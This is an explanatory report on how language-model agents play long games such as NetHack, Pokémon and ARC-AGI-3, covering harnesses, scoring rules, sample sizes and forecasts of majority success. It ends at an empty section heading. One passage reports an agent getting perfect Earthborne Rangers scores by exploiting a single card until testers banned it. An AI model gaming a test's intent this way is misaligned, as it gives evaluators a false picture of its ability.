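# When Language-Model Agents Succeed More Often Than Not at Long Games: Trends, Causes and Forecasts

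## Long games as tests of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, that acts in an environment and sees the result of each action before choosing the next. Researchers test such agents on programming tasks, office software and, increasingly, long games. These games include NetHack, a dungeon game that takes people years to master; Pokémon; the card games Slay the Spire and Earthborne Rangers; and ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. The longer games can take thousands of moves to finish.

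Scores have risen quickly. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) lists ARC-AGI-3 scores of about 8 out of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol and about 80 for Claude Fable 5.2, two models from the same year. This speed raises the question of when agents will finish a given long game more often than not, meaning in over 50 percent of attempts under a stated pass condition, difficulty and set-up.

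### How a language model plays a game

A language model takes in text, and often images, and produces text, so it needs a program around it, called the harness, to play a game. The harness gives the model the state of the game, turns its reply into a move, sends the move to the game and returns the result to the model. Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents* similarly defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A run is one attempt at a game, from start to finish.

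*BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał et al., 2024), a suite of six game environments, uses a very simple harness. The first prompt gives the model the rules and a list of available actions. Each turn, the model receives a description of its surroundings and its recent history (16 observations), then replies with one action in natural language. If the action does not exist, the harness returns an error message, makes a default move, such as standing still or stepping north, and logs the error. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika et al., 2025), which uses 25 Infocom text adventures from the 1980s, also has the model write a short piece of reasoning before each command, and adds both to the history for the next turn.

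In this invented example, an agent is 450 moves into a text dungeon. The harness shows it a flooded cellar with a lever on the north wall and a stair going up. The agent recalls from a chapel plaque it read on move 40 that the lever is linked to a sluice gate upstairs, so it replies "go up". The harness passes on the command and adds the description of the next room to the history. On move 451 the agent tries to force the gate with a crowbar, but it left the crowbar in the chapel. The game rejects the command, and the harness adds the rejection to the history too. The agent walks back for the crowbar and opens the gate on move 459.

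By now the history is long, and a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. This limit, called the context window, is measured in tokens (a token is a short word or a piece of a longer one). If each turn adds 250 tokens and the window holds 128,000, the history passes 90 percent of the window on move 461. In Inspect, the testing software of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the harness steps in at 90 percent by default, according to UK AISI's *Compaction*. It warns the agent to save what matters, and the agent writes a note to a file saying that the gate is open, the lever has not yet been pulled and the crowbar is in hand. A model then replaces the history with a summary, a step called compaction, and play continues from the summary.

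The summary omits one instruction from the plaque, which is to shut the cellar door before pulling the lever. On move 470 the agent pulls the lever with the door open. Water pours into the next room and sweeps away a key that the agent will need 600 moves later. The game prints no error message, so neither the agent nor a person watching has any sign that the run is already lost.

Anthropic warns of this kind of loss, since a detail that seems unimportant when the harness discards it can turn out to matter much later. Besides summarising, UK AISI offer two cruder ways to make room, deleting old tool results or cutting the oldest messages, and recommend them for short and medium tasks. An agent can also keep notes outside the context window. While playing Pokémon, Claude kept tallies over thousands of game steps, along with maps and lists of what had worked in combat, and reread them after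 each context reset. OpenAI's *Building Reliable Agents with Memory and Compaction* distinguishes compaction, which helps the current run continue, from memory, which helps later runs start with the lessons of earlier ones.

Anthropic reports that models recall facts less accurately as the context window fills, so a larger window may not solve the problem. This is partly because a model relates every token to every other, which makes n² pairs for n tokens. Phan and colleagues tested models without compaction, keeping the complete history for up to 500 steps. In the game *Wishbringer*, most of the models struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, although they only had to reverse their route and the history contained every direction. The method also uses many tokens, since the model receives the entire history again on each turn. For Claude Opus 4, the 25 games without hints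 used 524 million input tokens, or about 21 million a game, nearly all of it repeated text that the system could reuse from a cache.

### What makes a task long

In a long-horizon task, later steps depend on earlier ones, so early choices affect whether the player can reach the end. A thousand separate quiz questions are not a long-horizon task, because a wrong answer to one does not affect the others. In the harshest case, any single mistake ends the run. If mistakes also occur independently and at a constant rate, an agent must get about 99.93 percent of its steps right to finish a 1,000-step game half of the time.

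Most games are more forgiving than that, but some much more than others. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2025) grade games by fault tolerance in *lmgame-Bench*, a suite of six video games. In Sokoban, where the player pushes boxes around a warehouse, one bad push can make the puzzle unsolvable; in other games errors pile up but the player can recover. A test's designers can also change how forgiving a game is. Phan and colleagues save the game at every step and let the agent return to any earlier point, which removes much of the penalty for a mistake and makes the same adventure an easier test.

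Delayed feedback makes dependence harder to manage. A winning game of NetHack can take hundreds of thousands of steps, and a player who dies has to work out which step was the mistake. Hidden information adds to the difficulty because the player cannot see unexplored rooms or the next card in the deck, and so has to guess and to remember what earlier exploration revealed. Luo and colleagues describe FlashAdventure, a set of 34 graphical adventure games in which a clue from one scene determines what to do with an object in another. An agent has to remember the clue and notice when it applies.

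Researchers measure a game's length in moves or in human hours, and the two can differ widely. Infocom adventures can be solved in hundreds of commands but can take a person more than 30 hours, including time spent thinking and on failed attempts. Human hours can mean either the time to play a game once or the time to get good at it. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) puts one playthrough of the opening segment of Earthborne Rangers at 2 to 4 hours, while mastering the game can take dozens of playthroughs.

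| Game | Moves to complete | Human time | What the time refers to | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BabyAI (simple errands on a grid) | about 10 | seconds | mastery | Paglieri and colleagues |
| TextWorld (text mazes and household tasks) | about 100 | minutes | mastery | Paglieri and colleagues |
| Baba Is AI (puzzles with movable rules) | about 100 | hours | mastery | Paglieri and colleagues |
| Crafter (gathering and survival) | about 1,000 | hours | mastery | Paglieri and colleagues |
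| NetHack | 10,000 to 100,000 | years | mastery | Paglieri and colleagues |
| Infocom text adventures | hundreds | can exceed 30 hours | finishing one game | Phan and colleagues |

TextWorld takes minutes to master and Baba Is AI takes hours, though both need about the same number of moves. Move counts also depend on the harness. If it offers "walk to the stairs" as a single action, a journey of forty steps counts as one move, but the human hours don't change. Hours are a better measure of how much a person has to figure out, while move counts are a better measure of how many chances the agent has to go wrong and how much text it has to keep track of.

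### Why researchers use games, and the main objection

Games are convenient tests because their rules are explicit and, in most of them, the program registers a win, so nobody has to grade the result. A researcher can repeat a run as often as the budget allows. Paglieri and colleagues start each game from several random seeds (numbers that fix the layout), and because their games generate a new layout each time, a memorised solution is of little use. People have also played these games, so agents' results can be compared with theirs.

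Human baselines often rest on less evidence than they appear to. For Earthborne Rangers, Epoch AI relied on one experienced player's recollection of a near-perfect playthrough. More rigorous studies are under way. GameWorld, a set of 170 tasks in 34 browser games that Luo and colleagues review, uses one novice and one expert for human comparison.

Popular games are also hard to use as tests because their walkthroughs and fan transcripts are widely available online and may well be in the models' training data. Hu and colleagues found that in the courtroom game *Ace Attorney*, models whose output resembled fan transcripts scored higher. The correlation disappeared once the researchers masked names, paraphrased the text and required explicit reasoning. Lowe and Keemink renamed every term in *Slay the Spire* and found that part of the models' performance depended on prior knowledge of the game.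 Epoch AI chose an obscure board game partly to avoid this problem.

The main objection to game tests is that skill at a game may not transfer to other tasks. An agent that beats Slay the Spire through one harness has not shown that it can do so through another, or that it can process insurance claims. Evidence from games gives this worry decent support. Luo and colleagues treat strong play in one game and transfer to another as separate achievements, and they cite older Atari experiments in which a trained player failed when only the game's mode changed.

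Training experiments give mixed evidence on whether gains from games carry over to other tasks. Hu and colleagues trained a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, on a simplified Sokoban. Its score then rose from 7.0 to 19.1 on WebShop, a simulated online shopping task, and from 9.0 to 29.5 on a two-dimensional version of Blocksworld, a block-arranging problem. It stayed at about 89 on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, and fell from 25.0 to 17.5 on BIRD, a test of writing database queries. However, *GlyphBench* (2026) cites an earlier experiment, ViGaL, in which training on visual arcade games improved results on MathVista, a test of mathematical reasoning with images. These experiments measure what a model gains from training on games, and they provide little evidence on whether a leading model's score on a long game predicts its usefulness at work.

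Defenders of game tests reply that a game can isolate an ability that real work mixes with many others. Hu and colleagues test planning by giving the model Sokoban as a list of coordinates, so that poor visual perception cannot explain a failure. Phan and colleagues test memory by forbidding outside tools, so that the model has only its history to rely on. Epoch AI test learning by having agents play Earthborne Rangers 10 or 30 times in a row, encouraging them to take notes, and telling them to maximise their score on the last fifth of the playthroughs. They argue that working out an unfamiliar game is similar enough to working out a new job to be a reasonable proxy for it.

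The reply is persuasive when games are used to find weaknesses, since an agent that loses track of its own route through a text adventure will probably lose track of things elsewhere. It is less persuasive when an agent does well, because a game has fixed rules and usually an unambiguous goal, and many of these tests also pause the game while the model computes. Whether skill at games transfers to other tasks affects how much it would matter if agents crossed the 50 percent line, but not whether a forecast of that crossing comes true.

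### Three kinds of game test

Some tests are games that the agent wins or loses. NetHack and Slay the Spire have a definite ending, so the natural measure is the success rate, the share of runs that reach it. This is the easiest kind of score to interpret, but it takes a lot of play to collect, because a run can last thousands of moves and yields only a single yes or no. With ten runs, one result can change the success rate by ten percentage points.

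Other tests consist of separate puzzles or a series of levels. Baba Is AI has 40 puzzles, and a tester can report the share that the agent solves. A score of 50 percent may mean that the agent solves only the easier half of the puzzles, which is different from having an even chance on each. ARC-AGI-3 also consists of levels, but its score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number people take, so an agent can finish a level and still lose points for unnecessary actions.

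The remaining tests count objectives. Epoch AI scores Earthborne Rangers out of 21 objectives. Phan and colleagues mark checkpoints on the way to the end of each adventure, take the highest share the agent reaches at any point in the run, and average over the 25 games. These progress scores give partial credit, so they are useful while agents are still too weak to finish a game, but they can be much higher than the success rate. Five runs that each reach 12 of 21 objectives have an average progress score of 57 percent but a success rate of zero, if passing means completing all 21.

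Some published averages combine all-or-nothing scores with partial scores. In BALROG, a MiniHack or Baba Is AI run scores either 0 or 100, while NetHack, Crafter and TextWorld runs can score anywhere in between, and the headline figure averages them all. Readers therefore can't work out from a BALROG average of 50 how many runs succeeded.

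## Deciding what counts as majority success

An agent can score above 50 percent on one measure and well below it on another for the same runs. Suppose an agent plays five different games twice each. It wins both runs of one game, one run of each of two others, and neither run of the remaining two. It gets halfway through each of the six runs it loses.

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Runs won | 4 of 10, or 40 percent |
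| Games won at least once in two runs | 3 of 5, or 60 percent |
| Games won in both runs | 1 of 5, or 20 percent |
| Mean progress score | 70 percent |

Majority success is a success rate above 50 percent under a stated pass condition, difficulty and harness. An agent that wins 40 percent of its runs falls short of it. The crossing date is the date the best published result first passes 50 percent. If a test has many separate tasks, the share of tasks solved can serve as the success rate.

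### What a score of 50 means on ARC-AGI-3

The ARC-AGI-3 score is easy to mistake for a success rate. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, sets out the scoring rule in its technical report, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026). An agent earns a score for each level that it finishes:

level score = (human actions / agent actions)²

Only moves that reach the game count as actions, so the agent can reason or use tools for any length of time without lowering its score. The human baseline is the upper median action count among first-time players who finished the level, which is the third-lowest count if four or five people finished. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline scores 25 percent for the level, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1 percent. The designers squared the ratio of human to agent actions because the plain ratio would give half credit for twice the human actions,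 which they considered too generous.

A level that the agent doesn't finish scores zero. The scorer then takes a weighted average over the game's levels, with weight 1 for level 1, weight 2 for level 2 and so on. In a six-level game the weights add up to 21, so the easy opening level contributes 1/21 of the score and the last level 6/21. The total is the plain average over all games. Very different kinds of play can therefore produce a 50:

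| How the agent plays | Score | Games finished |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes every level with 1.41 times the human actions | 50 | all |
| Finishes half the games at human efficiency, and no level of the others | 50 | half |
| In six-level games, finishes four levels in nine games out of ten and five levels in the tenth, at human efficiency | 50 | none |
| Finishes every level with twice the human actions | 25 | all |

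The number 1.41 is the square root of 2, since (1/1.41)² is one half. The agent that finishes no game can score 50 because four of the six levels carry 10/21 of the weight (about 48 percent) and five carry 15/21 (about 71 percent). If success means finishing a game, an agent that scores 50 could therefore have any success rate from 0 to 100 percent.

The budget also affects the two measures differently. ARC Prize stops an agent that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. Finishing the level after that would earn at most 4 percent, so the cut-off hardly changes the score. But it could lower a success rate a lot, because an agent that would have finished with six times the human number of actions counts as having failed.

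ARC Prize revised the rule within weeks of launch. At launch, in March 2026, the human baseline came from the second-best of ten players and no level could earn more than 100 percent, according to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for switching to a median player and a cap of 115 percent. In at least one level, an unlucky early choice could make the second-best player's count unreachable, and a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100 percent. A separate cap keeps each game's score at or below the weighted share of levels finished, so strong play on early levels cannot make up for unfinished later ones.

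ARC Prize puts the net effect of the revision at half a percentage point, but the effect on a single level can be much larger. If the second-best person needed 20 actions and the median person needed 28, an agent that takes 28 scores 51 percent under the old rule and 100 percent under the new one.

The published versions of the current rule also disagree slightly. The formula in the technical report caps the ratio at 1.15 and then squares it, so a level can score up to 132 percent, while ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* caps the level's score at 115 percent. An agent that beats the human number by 15 percent on half of a game's weighted levels and uses its whole action budget to finish the rest would get about 68 for the game under the report's formula and about 60 under the other. This difference would rarely decide whether a total passes 50, but a question that depends on a close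 result should name the official scorer as the authority.

Scores mean something different on other tests. *VISTA* (2026), which presents a visual harness, also uses the AI GameStore set, where 100 is the median human's points in a game and the total is a geometric mean. A score of 50 on a game is therefore roughly half the points of a typical person, and scores of 25 and 100 on two games average to 50, rather than the 62.5 that an arithmetic mean would give.

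### The better of two attempts

In Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, an agent plays the opening segment ten times in a row. It uses the first eight playthroughs to learn and receives the better of its last two scores.

Scoring an agent on the better of two playthroughs raises its pass rate. If each playthrough passes with probability p, and the two are independent, both fail with probability (1 − p)², so at least one passes with probability 1 − (1 − p)². This reaches one half when p = 1 − √0.5, or about 0.29. An agent that fails seven playthroughs in ten would pass more often than not under a best-of-two rule. With five attempts the required p falls to about 0.13, and with ten to about 0.07.

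This arithmetic applies to a yes-or-no event, such as reaching all 21 objectives, but not to Epoch AI's published score, which is the share of objectives reached. The independence assumption is also doubtful. Both scored playthroughs draw on the same practice and notes, so they will tend to succeed or fail together, and the p needed for an even chance then lies between 0.29 and 0.50.

Counting only the best playthrough also raises partial scores. If two playthroughs complete 8 and 12 of the 21 objectives, their average is 48 percent, while the better one alone gives 57 percent. Epoch AI switched to the best playthrough on 27 July 2026, having previously averaged the last fifth of the playthroughs. For a few weeks from August, it also tested each model at two compaction thresholds and kept the better result. GPT-5.5's scores at the two thresholds differed by 13.3 percentage points, which is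 enough to move a score across the 50 percent line.

Prediction markets sometimes do the opposite and call for several wins in a row. Manifold's *LLM agent is able to reliably beat Slay the Spire 2* requires three consecutive wins at the lowest difficulty. An agent needs a success rate of 79 percent to have an even chance of winning three straight games. But if the number of games is unlimited, an agent with a 50 percent success rate will get a streak of three after 14 games on average, and one with a 30 percent rate after about 51. The question's creator seems to have noticed this problem, and added that a "reliable" agent should have a better than 75 percent chance of a win streak. If that means winning three games out of three, the success rate has to be about 91 percent.

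### What a forecast question has to fix

The pass condition needs the most care, but a change in difficulty can change the result just as much. Whether agents beat Slay the Spire more often than not depends on the difficulty setting. Frontier models win over 90 percent of games at the easiest setting and at most 20 percent at the hardest, according to the summaries of Epoch AI's October 2026 reports in its *Benjamin Ou*.

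The harness and the budget can matter more than the choice of model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports twelve scores for one model on the same games. In the Standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model saves, Astra scored 38.6 percent at medium reasoning effort and 54.8 percent at high. In the Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations, it scored above 96 percent at every setting. Press reports compared the highest Provider Adapter score, 99.9 percent, with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 percent, which came from the Standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* corrects this comparison and says that TNW's launch coverage had made it too.

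Even a carefully written question from the spring could have become ambiguous if it referred to "the official score". In its technical report, ARC Prize promised that official scores would use no harness, meaning none built for the task. In September it announced that it would report the Standard and Provider Adapter results side by side, which gave two official scores. For Astra at medium effort, they fell on opposite sides of 50.

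Results reported under the same test name can also come from different sets of tasks. ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones for testing models through their developers' servers, and 55 fully private ones for a competition. The public games are deliberately easier, and ARC Prize leaves scores on them off its official leaderboard. To show why, it released a program that scores 100 percent on them by replaying human moves. Independent researchers often have access only to the public games, so *Schema* (2026) reports results on that set, which has 183 levels. Some of its comparisons use only ten of the games. The public set has also changed over time. ARC Prize listed new versions of 15 of the 25 games in the same update that revised the scoring rule.

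Testers sometimes change a game because an agent has done too well at it. GPT-6 Astra got a perfect Earthborne Rangers score on over half its attempts by exploiting one powerful card, and Epoch AI then banned the card. Epoch AI argues that the test should measure learning in general, not whether an agent finds one trick. That is reasonable, but a question about "a perfect score on EBR-bench" now refers to a different game than it did before the ban.

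Calculating a success rate also requires counting the losses. In September 2026 a hobbyist, Jacopo Attolini, announced a bot built on Astra that could "reliably" beat the hardest combination in the card game Balatro. He later conceded that "reliably" might be too strong and said that the bot had "repeatedly beaten" it, according to Tom's Hardware's *AI enthusiast builds GPT-6 Astra-powered bot to take on Balatro's Gold Stake*. Without the number of attempts, we can't calculate a success rate from those wins. ARC Prize's community leaderboard has a related weakness, because developers report their own scores and ARC Prize doesn't check them by default.

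An official source can have gaps too. In late July 2026, ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* showed only systems that cost less than $10,000 to run, so it omitted all twelve of Astra's results, which each cost more than $17,000. A judge who relied only on the leaderboard could have missed the crossing.

The following question would avoid most of these problems. Will a language-model agent win more than 100 of 200 consecutive runs of a named version of Slay the Spire 2, at the lowest difficulty, before 1 July 2027? Each run uses a new random seed, and the agent may not reload saved games or use a solver to pick moves. It may spend up to $50 a run. The tester announces the series in advance and publishes every log, and somebody outside the model's developer counts the wins. These conditions are tedious to write out, and few published tests would meet them today, but people who disagree about the answer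 would at least be forecasting the same event.

### How many runs it takes

Published results on long games often use only five or ten runs, far fewer than the 200 in that example, and such small samples leave a wide range of possible success rates. The 95 percent Wilson interval is the usual way to state this range. It contains every true rate p for which the observed share of wins lies within 1.96 standard errors of p, where the standard error is √(p(1 − p)/n) for n runs. Three wins in five runs give an interval of 23 to 88 percent, so the agent's true success rate could plausibly be well below or well above half.

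The Decoder's *AI agents win at Slay the Spire 2* reports an experiment with AgenticSTS, a harness that rebuilds the agent's prompt for every decision. The agent won 3 of 10 games without stored memory and 6 of 10 with a library of tactical rules. The Decoder calls this a doubling of the win rate, but the intervals, 11 to 60 percent and 31 to 83 percent, overlap heavily. If the library made no difference, a gap of three or more wins in either direction would still turn up in about 37 percent of such comparisons (by Fisher's exact test). The library may well help, but twenty games are too few to establish that it does, or that the agent wins more than half the time with it.

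How many runs would show that an agent with a true success rate of 60 percent is above half? At a true rate of 50 percent the standard error is 0.5/√n, so an observed share of 60 percent clears the line once 0.1 exceeds 1.96 × 0.5/√n, which happens at 97 runs. Sixty wins in 100 runs just suffice, with an interval of 50.2 to 69.1 percent. However, an agent with a true rate of 60 percent wins 60 or more games in a series of 100 only slightly more than half the time. To have an 80 percent chance of a conclusive result, the tester needs about 195 runs. The number falls quickly as the agent improves:

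| True success rate | Runs needed for an 80 percent chance of showing that it exceeds half |
|---|---|
| 55 percent | about 780 |
| 60 percent | about 195 |
| 70 percent | about 50 |
| 80 percent | about 20 |
| 90 percent | about 10 |

These figures assume independent runs. If an agent carries notes from one run to the next, or if all its runs share a few random seeds, the effective number of runs is smaller.

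Small samples also pull the crossing date forward, because that date is defined by the best published result. Suppose researchers test ten agents on a game, five runs each, and every agent has a true success rate of 40 percent. The chance that a particular agent wins at least three of its five runs is 32 percent, but the chance that at least one of the ten does so is 98 percent. Researchers will therefore almost certainly publish a success rate of 60 percent or better, even though no agent's true rate is above 40 percent. Requiring a minimum number of runs in the question removes most of this effect, and retesting the winning agent removes nearly all of it.

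Sampling error matters much less if agents' win rates jump from low to high. Five wins in five runs give a confidence interval of 57 to 100 percent. At the easiest setting of Slay the Spire, models went from barely winning to winning over 90 percent of runs within months, and a modest number of runs is enough to detect that change. The number of runs matters mainly when a score stays between about 40 and 70 percent.

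### Why 50 percent, and what it leaves out

The 50 percent line has a mathematical advantage over other thresholds. Forecasters often assume that the log-odds of success, ln(p/(1 − p)), rise in a straight line over time. The success rate then follows an S-shaped logistic curve:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

Here t₀ is the date on which p reaches 50 percent, and k is the amount by which the log-odds rise per unit of time. The curve's slope is k·p(1 − p), which is largest when p is 50 percent. The same improvement in an agent therefore raises its score about five times as much at 50 percent as at 95 percent.

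This steepness makes the date of the midpoint easier to measure than the date of any other crossing. For a given number of runs, the sampling error in p is also largest at 50 percent, but the steeper slope more than offsets this. Dividing the sampling error by the slope gives the error in time, 1/(k√(n·p(1 − p))). If the log-odds rise by 1 a month (k = 1) and a tester makes 100 runs (n = 100), the standard error is 0.2 months at 50 percent and 1 month at 99 percent.

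The 50 percent threshold has this advantage only if the curve runs from 0 to 100 percent. In a card game where 30 percent of deals are unwinnable, the success rate levels off at 70 percent and the curve is steepest at 35 percent. The 50 percent threshold then falls in the upper part of the curve and loses its advantage.

Majority success is a much lower bar than reliability. An agent that wins half its games has a one-in-eight chance of winning three in a row and about a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning ten in a row. Anyone who wants to depend on an agent will ask for a higher rate, which is why some forecasts of task length use 80 percent.

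Fifty percent does not mark human level either. ARC Prize says that people can solve 100 percent of its games, meaning that at least two people, usually out of about ten, finished each one. But in its data for the 25 public games, only 145 of 342 plays (42 percent) ended with the whole game solved, and only six of the games were finished by more than half of their players. People do even worse at Slay the Spire 2, winning 16 percent of their games at the lowest difficulty, according to its developers. An agent that reached majority success there would win about three times as often as people do.

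## The record on NetHack and Pokémon

Language-model agents finished several Pokémon games in 2025. A blogger reported what seems to be the first NetHack win by such an agent in September 2026, and typical scores on the game are still low. Both games are decades old and thoroughly documented by players, so a lack of information can't explain the difference. Much of it comes from how severely each game punishes mistakes.

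### How BALROG measures progress in NetHack

To win NetHack, a player must go down into a dungeon with more than 50 levels, find the Amulet of Yendor and bring it back up. Players call this an ascension. Death is permanent, and each new game takes place in a newly generated dungeon.

NetHack's in-game score is a poor guide to how close a player came to winning, because winners finish with anything from a few hundred thousand to several million points. Paglieri and colleagues built a different measure for BALROG, their suite of games. According to *NetHack Learning Environment*, a page on the suite's website, they used records of games played by people to calculate the probability that a player who reaches a given dungeon level goes on to win, and did the same for each experience level. An agent's run receives the higher of its two probabilities. The starting position counts as 0 percent and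 a win as 100 percent.

A run that scores 20 percent has therefore reached a point from which about one in five human players goes on to win. The agent's own chances from there are probably worse, because a person who gets that deep has usually collected armour and gained experience on the way. An agent that hurries down every staircase it finds gets the same credit for depth but arrives with a weak character.

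### NetHack scores from 2024 to 2026

In the original tests of November 2024, OpenAI's o1-preview came first with an average of 1.57 percent over five runs and a standard error of 0.40. GPT-4o averaged 0.37 percent, with a standard error also of 0.37. The mean and standard error are equal when only one run scores above zero, so four of GPT-4o's five runs apparently made no measurable progress. Four other models scored zero in every run.

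Not knowing the rules was only a small part of the problem. Paglieri and colleagues found that models playing NetHack often walked up the first staircase and out of the dungeon, which ends the game at once. They also ate rotten food and died from it. When the researchers asked about these moves in a separate conversation, the models correctly described them as deadly. The researchers call this a "knowing-doing" gap.

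Agents do better when they can choose larger actions. For *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder*, Cupiał, Tuyls and colleagues (2026) wrote a library of 78 small programs for common NetHack activities, such as exploring a level or fighting a monster at close range. The language model picks a program, which issues individual commands until it finishes or something unexpected happens, such as a loss of health. Average progress across 14 models rose from 0.69 percent with single commands to 1.98 percent with the programs. The cost of a run fell from $4.35 to $0.59 because the model had far fewer decisions to make.

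GPT-5 was the strongest of the 14. With the programs it reached dungeon level 4 in 84 percent of its runs, against 3 percent without them, though level 4 is still in the first tenth of the dungeon. The same researchers also tested GPT-5 on MiniHack, a set of short tasks made from parts of NetHack. With the programs it was nearly perfect at finding its way through corridors, and it succeeded in 97 percent of runs at a task that involves finding a wand and fighting with it. It succeeded in 25 percent of runs on the hardest quest, which combines several such skills. An agent can evidently be good at many parts of NetHack and still be very far from finishing it.

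Newer models and harnesses have pushed the best published scores much higher. Most of the recent figures come from *PRO-LONG* (Fox, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which gave coding agents a complete log of the game so far and let them search it with programs. *PRO-LONG* also collected the best earlier results, including those of Glyphbox, a harness built for NetHack.

| Model and harness | Best progress score | Selected from |
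|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, Glyphbox | 12.56 percent | 37 runs |
| GPT-6 Astra, BALROG's standard harness | 20.61 percent | 5 runs |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG, first attempt at a dungeon | 25.66 percent | 10 runs |
| Kimi K3, PRO-LONG, five attempts at each dungeon | 37.9 percent | 15 series of five |
| GPT-5.6, PRO-LONG, five attempts at each dungeon | 40.8 percent | 10 series of five |

These figures are not directly comparable with o1-preview's 1.57 percent, which is an average. Every score in the table is the best of several runs, and the number of runs varies. The task in the last two rows was also easier. Ordinary NetHack generates a new dungeon for each game, but here the agent played the same one five times in a row and kept its log throughout. By the fifth attempt, it could look up where the stairs were and what had killed it before.

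Averages from the repeated-dungeon test are less dramatic. Fox and colleagues took the best score from each series of five attempts and averaged these across all the series. GPT-5.6 averaged 24.5 percent with the log and 13.5 percent without it, while Kimi K3 averaged 11.3 percent with the log and 5.1 percent without it. On the first attempt at a dungeon, all the agents scored poorly and the log made only a modest difference.

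The test also makes an outright win unlikely, because Fox and colleagues stop each attempt after 20,000 actions and a successful game often takes tens of thousands. An agent could be playing well enough to win eventually and still run out of actions. Estimating a success rate would require a higher limit and a bigger budget.

### One win in three attempts

Kenny (2026), in *An LLM Beat NetHack*, reports that GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack 3.6.7 on 21 September 2026, after 37,140 game turns. The agent played through a terminal on Hardfought, a public server that records its games. Kenny describes the win as the first by a language-model agent "to my knowledge", and links to the server's record of the game.

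Kenny had been working on the problem since at least January, when the plan was to hand-build a harness that would show the model exactly what it needed. For the winning run, Astra wrote the harness itself, and Kenny didn't read the code. Astra could send moves in batches, hand tedious jobs to helper programs and keep its memory in files. It also had access to the game's source code while it played.

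Astra came close to winning NetHack on its first attempt and won on its third. This is strong evidence that an agent can win, but weak evidence about how often. One win in three gives a 95 percent Wilson interval of 6 to 79 percent, and that interval assumes the number of games was fixed in advance. If a tester plays until the first win and publishes, the share of wins tends to overstate the true win rate. People are also less likely to report runs in which the agent died early, such as on level 5.

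The choice of character helped too. Astra played a dwarven Valkyrie, a tough fighter that experienced players often recommend to beginners. Ryan, Khan and Wilson (2026), in *Beating the frontier on NetHack*, argue that the wins so far, by both hand-written bots and AI, were narrow and depended on lucky dungeons and beginner-friendly characters. They work for Antithesis, a software-testing company that is promoting its own NetHack system, so they have a reason to play down earlier wins. But nobody has published a series of games that would prove them wrong.

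Hand-written bots had also won before any language model did. By 2020, bots had two known ascensions, one of which, in 2019, relied on predicting the game's random numbers. A question about whether "an AI" will beat NetHack could therefore have resolved years ago, depending on its wording.

Astra had very different resources when it won than it had on BALROG, where its best score was 20.61 percent. In BALROG's harness, the agent sees only its recent history and has no tools. Kenny's agent had its own software, its own files, the source code and a sturdy character. Five BALROG runs and three public games are too few to determine how much each of these contributed to the difference in results.

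### How BALROG's average can pass half without NetHack

NetHack counts for one sixth of the overall BALROG average that Paglieri and colleagues publish. An agent that scores zero on NetHack and 100 percent on the other five games still averages 83 percent. An agent that scores 2 percent on NetHack needs to average only 69 percent on the other five to reach 58 percent overall.

The first results, from 2024, showed the same pattern. Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the text-only table with an average of 32.64 percent despite scoring well under 1 percent on NetHack, so its average on the other five games was about 39 percent. The overall average also concealed failures on MiniHack, where no model solved a single run of the quest or the box-pushing puzzles.

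BabyAI's simple tasks count for as much as NetHack in BALROG's average, so the easier games will mostly decide when that average passes 50 percent. Anyone forecasting the overall score should estimate each game separately and then average the estimates, because the trend in the overall score mostly reflects games that have little to do with long-horizon play.

### The Pokémon playthroughs

In the main Pokémon games, the player explores a region, catches and trains creatures, defeats a series of gym leaders and then faces a final set of battles. *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) reviews the runs that made Pokémon a popular test of language models in 2025.

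Early Pokémon runs went badly. In February 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet took 35,000 actions to complete a small section of *Pokémon Red*, then stalled. Later that year, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro completed *Pokémon Blue* in 406 hours. GPT-5 then finished *Red* in 6,470 steps, while o3, an earlier OpenAI model, took 18,184. By March 2026, Gemini 3 Pro had completed a game in 173 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Victory Road, the last stretch before the final battles.

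These runs show that agents went from getting stuck to finishing within about a year, but they aren't a sound basis for ranking the models. The 406 hours can't be compared with the 6,470 steps without knowing how long each step took. Hours also depend partly on how fast the company's servers respond, and step counts depend on what the harness accepts as one action. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took more than five times as many actions to play part of the game as GPT-5 took steps to finish it, but some of that gap may come from differences in counting.

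The comparison between o3 and GPT-5 is the most informative because both finished the same game and both runs were measured in steps. GPT-5 took 64 percent fewer steps, but each figure comes from a single playthrough, and any change in the harness between the two would also affect the result.

The harnesses also differed in how much they helped the model. Claude had its notes and maps, and some harnesses had built-in assumptions that made it easier for the model to understand what was on the screen. A harness that reads the map from the game's memory and plots a path to the next door does a job that many models do poorly. Karten and colleagues conclude that nobody could tell whether a success was due to the model, the agent's design or this kind of help.

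A completed playthrough also doesn't establish a success rate. One success in one run has a 95 percent Wilson interval of 21 to 100 percent, and that interval doesn't account for abandoned runs that nobody reported.

Pokémon poses a further difficulty because the player can hardly lose. After a defeat, the player returns to a healing spot, loses some money and can try again. A run fails only if the agent gets permanently stuck or the tester gives up, so the success rate depends heavily on how long the tester will wait.

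### What the PokéAgent Challenge standardised

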